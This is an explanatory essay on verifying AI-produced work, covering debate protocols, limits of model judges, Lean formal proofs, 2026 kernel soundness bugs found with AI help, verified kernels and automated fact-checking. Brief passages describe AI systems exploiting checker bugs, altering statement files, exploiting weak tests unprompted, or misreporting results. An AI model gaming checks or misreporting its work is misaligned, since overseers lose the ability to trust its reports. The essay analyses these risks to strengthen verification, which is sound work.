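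A second objection is that many questions don't break down like a pile of invoices. Whether a policy is fair, or a research plan is promising, depends on weighing many considerations against one another, and no single one settles it. Even a question with a definite answer may be hard to split up. Suppose the honest debater knows from the bank balance that the invoice total is wrong but can't see the invoices. It can't say which half contains the error, so the false claim survives the debate. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano called this problem *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can build a long argument whose flaw neither side can find.

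One response is to design protocols in which the honest side needs only a reasonable amount of computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes replacing debate with interactive proofs that have this property, which are called *doubly efficient*. The judge can then no longer be swayed by rhetoric, but the question must again be specified exactly. For questions that can't be specified exactly, supporters of debate can fairly say that it only has to do better than listening to one adviser. That is a good reason for a person to use debate when making a decision, but a weaker reason to train on the verdicts, because training reinforces whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

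### How much can a weaker judge save?

Developers also use model judges to measure how accurate a new model is, and a small set of true labels can show how far the judge's average is off. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this method does surprisingly little to reduce the number of true labels needed when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates.

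A fairly accurate judge can even rank models backwards if its scores aren't corrected. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two newer models answer 88% and 92% correctly, including every question the judge gets right. The judge marks answers correct when they match its own. The weaker model matches on the 84% that both get right and the 12% that both get wrong, for a score of 96%. The better model scores only 92%, because it disagrees with more of the judge's mistakes.

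To remove such bias, a developer can collect the judge's scores $\tilde s$ on a large number $N$ of answers, and true scores $s$ as well on a small number $n$. The estimate of the model's accuracy is then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

The first term is the judge's average and the second corrects it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge scores and the best possible weighting of the two terms, the developer gets the precision of at most

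$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

true labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method based on the same data does better. They then show that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, $\rho^2$ is at most 1/2. The $n$ true labels are then worth at most $2n$, so the judge can't reduce the number needed by more than half.

The actual saving is often smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 92% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are right 89.8% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only 0.28. An evaluation that would need 1,000 true labels without the judge still needs about 716 with it. The judge's mistakes are about as common as the model's, so they obscure the accuracy the developer wants to measure.

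The possible saving stayed below half on a benchmark of multiple-choice questions and another of chatbot replies, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts increased the saving a little, taking it just past half for one more model, Llama 3 70B. The theorem applies equally to crowdworkers who know less than the model they are grading.

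The limit rises as the judge improves. If the judge makes a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of true labels needed by a factor of at most $2/\epsilon$, so a tenfold reduction requires a judge with at most a fifth as many errors. This is possible when judging is much easier than the task itself. For example, twenty rounds of Freivalds' test are almost never wrong, even if the generator multiplies matrices far better than the verifier could. Debate could have a similar effect, but to cut the number of labels by more than half, it would have to make the judge right more often than the model under evaluation, which is much harder than improving on the judge's first opinion.

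## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Freivalds' test works only on matrix products, and every Self-Proving model needs a verifier written for its kind of question. A *proof assistant* can check a proof of almost any mathematical statement, as long as both the statement and the proof are in its formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. More than 700 contributors have built its library, Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

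### How Lean checks a proof

This short Lean theorem means that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The statement is `A ∧ B → B ∧ A`, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The proof is a function that takes `h`, a proof of "A and B", and returns a proof of "B and A". Since `h` is a pair, `h.1` proves A and `h.2` proves B, and the brackets join them in reverse order. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, works out what the expression proves and compares that with the statement. If the proof used `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` instead, the first part would prove A where the statement requires B, and Lean would reject it.

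Longer proofs work the same way, but their authors seldom write out every step. They use *tactics*, programs that find the steps for them, such as one that rearranges algebraic expressions. The kernel checks every proof it is given, so neither a faulty tactic nor an AI model can make a false theorem pass. Barring a bug in the kernel, a formal statement that passes is proved, whether a mathematician wrote the proof or a model found it by trying a million variations. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that OpenAI released with Lean proofs, notes that the yes-or-no verdict removes the need to trust the model. A mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement expresses the open problem.

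Passing the kernel's check also doesn't show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing papers that solved them. Formal versions of the proofs in those papers would have passed the check too.

People used to translate proofs into formal language by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Mathematicians call automatic translation *autoformalisation*, and in 2026 AI systems began to do it on a large scale. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

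Claims that a computer has checked a proof have therefore become common. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, recommends asking four questions about them:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only accepted axioms?
4. Do other kernels accept it too?

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

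Fermat's Last Theorem concerns equations of the form $a^n + b^n = c^n$. The Xena post gives a Lean version that amounts to this:

$$\forall\, a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\qquad n\ge 3\;\rightarrow\; a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and both sides are 0 when $a=b=c=0$ and $n=3$. The error is easy to miss, and Lean compiles the statement anyway because it is well-formed. A correct version has to require that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are greater than zero.

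Someone would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a textbook defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which $x+y=n$ has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, since $x=n$ and $y=0$ is always a solution. But the Lean function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a translation that uses it sets $n$ to 0. If the textbook then defines $r=1/(n+1)$ and claims that $(r+1)^2=r^2+2r+1$, Lean accepts a proof of the translated claim, although the textbook's $r$ doesn't exist.

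Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition of this kind, whether the number exists. Even a way to solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops) would not make this possible. They conclude that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In practice, a translator could still avoid ever accepting an empty definition by refusing each definition until it had proved that the object exists, though it would also refuse some good ones.

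Sometimes the mismatch is simpler, and the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new results from many areas of mathematics, about 45% of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code does not state the main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases (13%). Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and the post's author suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were finished.

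OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three lacked code, and a higher chance if they shared the same mistake. The better reason to trust the formal theorems is that the kernel has checked them. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs, which it describes as normal in research mathematics. It also noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, many papers still lacked this confirmation, although the Xena post reported no reason to expect the tests to fail.

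### How much people have to read

Comparing statements is usually much less work than checking a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that the release of OpenAI's ten results identifies twelve main formal statements, so a reader can check the translation by reading those instead of 249 pages.

The length of the proof hardly matters here. Fermat's Last Theorem has a 13-million-line proof, but its statement fits on one line and uses only whole numbers and powers. Other statements depend on concepts not yet defined in Mathlib, whose contents human experts check. In one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, the missing definitions and their supporting material take more than 10,000 lines.

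The classification of finite simple groups shows how difficult this can become. A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another gives a transformation that is also in the collection, and each can be undone. The finite simple groups are those that can't be broken down into smaller groups, and all finite groups are built from them. The classification lists them as several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called *sporadic* groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents formalised the proof in 24 days. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the formal version has 43.1 million lines.

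The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. At one line a second, a person could read the definitions in about an hour and a half, but reading the whole proof would take 12,000 hours. Understanding the definitions would take far longer than reading them, since they describe some of the most complicated objects in algebra. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

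The post argues that the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the definitions are correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the classification would be false. But this protects only against missing groups. If a definition accidentally let in extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list, and the theorem would remain provable.

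Proving known facts about the defined objects can catch such errors. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and simplicity. Someone could test Axiom's definitions by proving that they describe the same groups as Höhn's.

Reading definitions takes more effort when one project builds on another. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) connected the classification to a second large body of Lean code. Guu found that a kernel check did not show that the definitions meant what mathematicians expected, or that they would keep their meaning after the next update. Guu calls the accumulation of unchecked definitions *semantic debt*, because later work reuses them as foundations. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a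 large, coordinated effort, but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

A case from spring 2026 supports this warning. Meta announced that AI had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. In its paper, Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Meta's system did check whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by using other AI models. The kernel could not catch these errors because it had only the mistranslated statements to check.

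### Compiling, axioms and other kernels

Someone has to run Lean on code to confirm that it compiles. The Xena post describes doing this for Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at Anthropic's request. Its author used a sandbox, since AI-generated code could in principle delete files, and quickly ran out of memory. The check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anyone may repeat such a check, but few people have the equipment, so most readers rely on someone else's report. Friedman believes results verified in Lean, but calls this reliance basically an appeal to authority.

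A proof can also compile without proving much. The kernel checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms in use, and anyone writing a file can add axioms. Someone could declare Fermat's Last Theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof while people work on the rest. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, including any use of `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard axioms, so an unfamiliar entry should be explained.

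A tool called Comparator automates much of this. A person puts the statement in one file, and the AI system puts its proof in another. According to the documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms, a successful check means that the proof is of the same statement, uses no axioms outside a permitted list and passes the kernel. The documentation also warns users not to compile the AI's file beforehand, because doing so could let it alter the file with the statement. The person then has to read only the statement and its definitions, as long as the AI system cannot change them.

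For the fourth question, a user can run a second kernel that other people wrote. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "nanoda"* describes nanoda, a kernel written in Rust. The instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, list it as an option in Comparator. Lean's kernel had a bug in 2026 that could have made it accept a false theorem. A second kernel would reject such a theorem unless it had a matching fault.

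### What the formal proof shows about the prose

AI-generated results often come with both an English proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not verify the English one. A model asked to translate a proof can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, but nothing in this process checks whether the code still follows the original reasoning. If the English proof is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different proof.

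They demonstrated this with GPT-6 Astra. A user gave it a supposed proof that

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0 \quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

which rewrote the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. That is wrong, since at $x=0$ the original expression is 1 and the rewritten one is −1. The correct factorisation is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, in which neither factor is negative on this range. The model found it and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result could easily conclude that the user's proof was correct.

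The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth external force, can develop a singularity in finite time. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that this establishes statements C and D of the official Millennium Prize problem. The theorem does not settle whether a singularity can form without an external force. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, the manuscript is 166 pages long, and after 88 hours of work by AI agents, formalising and verifying the result in Lean took another 17 hours.

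Bastounis and colleagues compared two estimates in the manuscript with the closest ones in the code. The first concerns a periodic function $F$ of two variables and the solution $N^{-1}F$ of an equation involving it. It bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution by derivatives of $F$:

$$\text{manuscript: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

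The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs one more derivative of $F$. The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves that make up the function. Let $|k|$ be the frequency of a wave. Solving the equation can multiply the wave's size by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to $|k|^m$. If $F$ has $m+4$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Together these give

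$$|k|\cdot|k|^m\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)}=|k|^{-3}$$

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the exponent of $|k|$ is below −2, so the manuscript's four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses five and sums terms of size $|k|^{-4}$. The mismatch therefore comes from a different derivation, not an error in the manuscript.

The second estimate limits the effect of pressure when comparing two possible flows. The manuscript's bound depends only on the size of the difference between their velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The manuscript cites a published theorem about the operators involved. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead, which introduces the extra dependence on the derivative. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about these passages, it described both mismatches in about three minutes each,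 although the prompts had told it which estimates to examine and that they might not match.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the manuscript is wrong. But whether every lemma in the manuscript is true as written remains unverified. For example, a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate in another problem can't cite the Lean proof for it.

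Their paper seems to have drawn no direct reply, and its central point is hard to dispute. They go too far, however, when they hold that a correct formal proof provides no information about the prose. It rules out the possibility that the prose argues for a false conclusion. Suppose a prose proof has an 80% chance of being correct, and that half of all theorems with faulty proofs are true anyway. Learning that the theorem is true raises the chance that the prose proof is correct to

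$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times 0.5}\approx 89\%$$

If nine in ten such theorems are true, the chance rises only to 82%. A formal proof is therefore usually only weak evidence for the prose.

Wrong proofs of true theorems also occur in published human mathematics. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in the published proof of an important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem another way (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). As Cook (2026) summarises it in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. The team reported the problem, whereas a system that repaired it silently would have produced an equally valid formal proof but left readers of the original article unaware of the mistake.

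The newest case is from December 2026, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to the standard sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that one counterexample is enough, and the formal theorem establishes that one exists. The code uses only Lean's standard axioms and has no missing steps. But it proves the result by counting monopoles, which are solutions to certain equations, while the lead paper uses a different tool, Khovanov homology. The six accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the formal theorem does not cover.

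Kim Morrison helped develop the theory that the lead paper uses. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that the lead paper's argument may be nonsense because it has no Lean proof yet, and invites others to help write one. A full formalisation of that argument, with each lemma stated as in the paper, would verify the prose much more directly, but people would have to compare every lemma with its formal version, not just the final theorem.

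### Software with a proof

Proof assistants can also verify programs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests using AI-written formal proofs to verify mission-critical algorithms. He considers this easier than formalising research mathematics and easier to justify financially. The gap between formal and prose proofs also matters less for programs, because users want a program to behave correctly and seldom care whether its proof follows the argument its author had in mind.

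They still depend on the specification. Suppose a developer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list $\ell$, along with a proof that the result is always in ascending order:

$$\forall \ell:\quad \text{Sorted}(\text{sort}(\ell))$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The developer also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

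$$\forall \ell:\quad \text{Sorted}(\text{sort}(\ell))\;\wedge\;\text{Rearrangement}(\text{sort}(\ell),\ell)$$

The program now has to sort correctly, but it may still take a year because the specification sets no time limit. In Sion and April's notation, the kernel establishes only $P \models S$, meaning that the program satisfies the specification. People still have to judge the specification itself and the assumptions $W$ about the environment.

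Those assumptions can fail even when the specification is right. A proof may treat whole numbers as unlimited in size, while the running program stores them in 32 bits. If two large numbers add up to more than 32 bits can hold, the program may get a negative result, which the proof does not cover. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the formal description of the program with the machine that will run it.

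## Who checks the proof checker?

In July 2026 a bug made Lean's kernel accept a false theorem.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture holds that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has found an exception.

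On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with the help of AI. It had no missing steps, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False`, a statement that Lean should never prove. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

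The bug was in how Lean's kernel checked definitions of new data types. A user might define a tree as a node with a list of smaller trees. This definition is *nested*, because trees appear inside another type, the list. The kernel generates an auxiliary definition from a nested one and checks that. Some types have *phantom* parameters, which they declare but never use in their contents. The auxiliary definition omitted these parameters, so the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for them. An expression there could break Lean's rules and lead to a contradiction. Ordinary Lean code could not reach the bug, because the software that prepares code for the kernel checks those parameters first. A file had to contain a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

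Nanoda did check the parameters, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted a field from a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. The old nanoda happened to accept the expression in the unchecked position. Jeremy Chen had reported this second bug, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the file. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

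Two kernels with unrelated bugs protect against accidental errors much better than one, since the same proof would have to trigger both bugs by chance. But someone trying to get an invalid proof accepted can look for a bug in each kernel and exploit both in one file. The second kernel makes this attack more work, but the chance of success is no longer the product of two small probabilities.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), Lawrence Paulson uses the episode to question the value of rechecking proofs. Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can examine, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car that won't start either. In the older design he prefers, which originated with Robin Milner, the programming language prevents code outside the kernel from creating a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs. Paulson also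 knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

Such cases appeared two days later, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. However, Selsam found these mistakes by deliberately searching for them, not in a proof that anyone had put forward as genuine.

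### The bug hunt

Before Kumar published his file, Patrick Hulin had already found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean team fixed it on 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this bug was less serious because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, where such a program had more direct ways to cheat. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists fixes for five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the one behind the Collatz file. Two of them could also get a false proof past Comparator, the tool that matches proofs to statements, unless the user ran another kernel as well.

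De Moura published a second postmortem, on the bug hunt, on 24 August. By then Selsam had reported three more ways to prove `False`, which OpenAI's internal models had found. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes them:

- The kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed, and combined them, so that $a=b$ and $b=c$ gave $a=c$. But its equality test sometimes fails to recognise equal expressions, so its answer about $a$ and $c$ could depend on what it had compared earlier. OpenAI's agent built two exploits from this, and nanoda caught both.
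- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it treated the expression as something else instead of rejecting it. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too. The Lean team believes that lean4lean, a third kernel, did not have this bug.
- Lean's runtime, the software that supports every running Lean program, counted references to each object with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a crafted proof could make the counter overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory. Kernels that don't use this runtime were unaffected.

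No single alternative kernel would have been enough. Lean4lean shared the July bug because its code for handling these definitions is translated from the official kernel. Nanoda accepted one of the false proofs in August.

All three bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so in practice they matter most if an AI system that cannot prove a theorem looks for a way to cheat. In *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean's kernels, writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts made to look that way. This is some reassurance, since he is likely to hear of such attempts. The bugs are still worth fixing, because coding agents do exploit weak tests without being asked.

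### A kernel with a proof of its own

Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a `lake check` command that exports a finished project and rechecks it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The process runs in a sandbox, which limits what malicious code in the project can do. A stricter mode also uses four other kernels and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

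Two of the four kernels come with proofs. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to help write a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It was meant to produce a second proof, in a simpler system, for every theorem it accepted. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it.

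The alternative was to prove once that a checker is sound, so that it doesn't have to justify every run. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote such a kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Breitner. "Consistent" means that any collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, where each type is interpreted as a set and each expression as a member of its type's set, so that all the theorems hold. `False` corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. Con-leche is also fast. It executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

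### Is this circular?

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. If a bug in the kernel made it accept a faulty proof, con-leche could be unsound too, so con-leche depends partly on the program it is supposed to back up.

This dependence is limited because the official kernel only has to check one published proof correctly, and other kernels can check that proof too, while people can search it for suspicious constructions. Without con-leche, the official kernel has to check every submitted proof correctly, including those built to exploit unknown bugs. Having con-leche check its own consistency proof would add little, because a checker that accepted every proof would also accept that one.

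Mathematics has a similar limit. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and with rules that a computer can check, cannot prove its own consistency. Nor would such a proof be reassuring if it existed, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Con-leche's theorem does not conflict with this result because it has an assumption:

$$\text{set theory is consistent}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{con-leche never accepts a proof of False}$$

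A sceptic can still doubt set theory, but mathematicians have used it for about a century without finding a contradiction. The implication also answers the concern that Lean's logic itself might be flawed even if every kernel implements it correctly. More tests of the kernel could not answer that concern.

The consistency proof also concerns con-leche's source code, but the computer runs the program that a compiler makes from that code. Ken Thompson explained the danger in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler that inserts a secret password into the Unix login program whenever it compiles that program. When it compiles its own source code, it inserts both tricks into the new copy of the compiler. The programmer can then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and they will survive in the compiled version, so nobody who reads the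 source of the compiler or the login program will find them.

Compilers can also be wrong by accident. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Ilunga used the two answers to derive a contradiction, and from it a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof used an option that accepts the results of compiled code. Lean's list of axioms included this extra assumption, so a reader who checked the list would have noticed it. But every kernel is compiled too, and no list of axioms shows whether the compiler compiled it correctly.

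To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean's compiler and runtime are unlikely to share a fault with Rust's, so a false proof is unlikely to pass both checkers.

| What could be wrong | Does con-leche's proof rule it out? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
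| The checker's source code | Yes | Kernels that other people wrote |
| Lean's logic | Yes, if set theory is consistent | – |
| Set theory | No | Long use without a contradiction |
| Lean's compiler or runtime | No | Con-ron, which uses Rust's |
| The hardware | No | Repeating the check on other machines |
| The official kernel's verdict on con-leche's proof | No | Checking that proof with other kernels |

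Another proof can replace some of these assumptions with others, but it cannot remove them all. The practical answer is to trust as little code as possible, check important proofs with several largely independent implementations, and publish enough for outsiders to repeat the checks.

### Rechecking the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function $\zeta$, which determine how prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib already had a formal statement of it:

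$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\neq 1,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Nobody could have read it in a day, but on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof. The export is a data file with no executable code, so a malicious program hidden in the library could not interfere with the checkers. Community members also put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matched that statement exactly.

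Andrew Sutherland of MIT published the results of his checks the same day as the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Nanoda accepted the full export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

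The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Both programs reported that they couldn't handle the file instead of accepting or rejecting it, so this was a failure of completeness, not soundness. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, and the joint statement the next day listed con-ron among the checkers used.

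Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, started again from Alpöge's archive (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He compiled every file, listed the axioms, and ran both the official kernel and nanoda without finding an error. He also published his scripts and a dated log that includes the problems he encountered.

These checks were less independent than one might assume from the number of people involved. Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. Models that share training can make the same mistakes, and a model could in principle misreport a result. But the verdicts came from programs, including the official kernel and nanoda, which people had developed before this proof existed. Anyone whose computer has enough memory can download Sutherland's export, compare its digital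 fingerprint with the published one and run a kernel on it without using Claude.

Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims and proves none of them outright.

### When proofs outgrow the checkers

Sutherland's export is 62 gigabytes unpacked. He recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for a full check with Comparator, while Con-leche alone needs about 50.

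De Moura mentions even larger projects, including a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem with more than 50 million lines and proposals for mathematical libraries of over a billion. If exports grow in proportion to the code, a billion lines would produce an export of about 3.6 terabytes, and con-leche would need about 3 terabytes of memory to check it. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels does not scale to such projects. The Lean team is working on more compact exports and on incremental checking, which would avoid rechecking all of a large library after a small change. Shorter proofs would help too, and a shortened version of the Riemann proof appeared five days after the original.

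## How can claims about the world be verified?

A Lean export contains everything a kernel needs to check the theorem in it, but no file could do the same for the claim "this drug lowers blood pressure". The claim leaves out who takes the drug, at what dose, for how long and compared with what, so a verifier has no exact statement to check. A researcher could fill these gaps by specifying that, in adults with hypertension, 10 milligrams a day for 12 weeks lowers systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) by at least 5 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) more than a placebo. This specification is usable, but it doesn't follow from any axioms. Its truth depends on what happens in people's arteries, and a computer has only reports of that. A program can check that a conclusion follows from a table of readings, but not that a nurse took the readings correctly.

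A verifier can either compare a claim with what others have reported or make a new observation. Automated fact-checkers do the former, which takes much less work.

### One claim and two sources

Suppose an AI system writes: "Zelpradine, approved in 2021, lowers systolic blood pressure by 12 mmHg." (The drug is invented.) A typical fact-checker handles this sentence in five stages:

1. Split the text into single claims. Here there are two: regulators approved zelpradine in 2021, and zelpradine lowers systolic pressure by 12 mmHg. If the splitter drops the first claim, nothing later will check it.
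2. Retrieve sources. A search finds a trial report and an article on a health website. If it misses a larger trial with a different result, no later stage can make up for that.
3. Judge whether each source supports each claim. In the trial, pressure fell by 12 mmHg on the drug and by 7 on a placebo, so the drug itself accounts for only about 5, and the report contradicts the claim. The article, which says the drug cuts blood pressure by 12 points, supports it. A judge that merely looks for the number 12 would count both as support. Neither source mentions the approval.
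4. Combine the judgements. The article took its figure from the trial, so it adds no evidence of its own, and the trial should decide. A checker that counts sources would see a tie or, after the mistake in stage 3, two votes in favour.
5. Accept, reject or abstain. The checker should reject the claim about the effect and abstain on the approval. A model that fills the gap from memory might instead confirm an approval that the regulator has since withdrawn.

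In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a model for the first stage, splitting the summaries that Google shows above its search results into single claims. In 100 summaries, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model left out 273 facts, about one in six. A user who sees that every extracted claim passed may not realise that the omitted facts were never checked.

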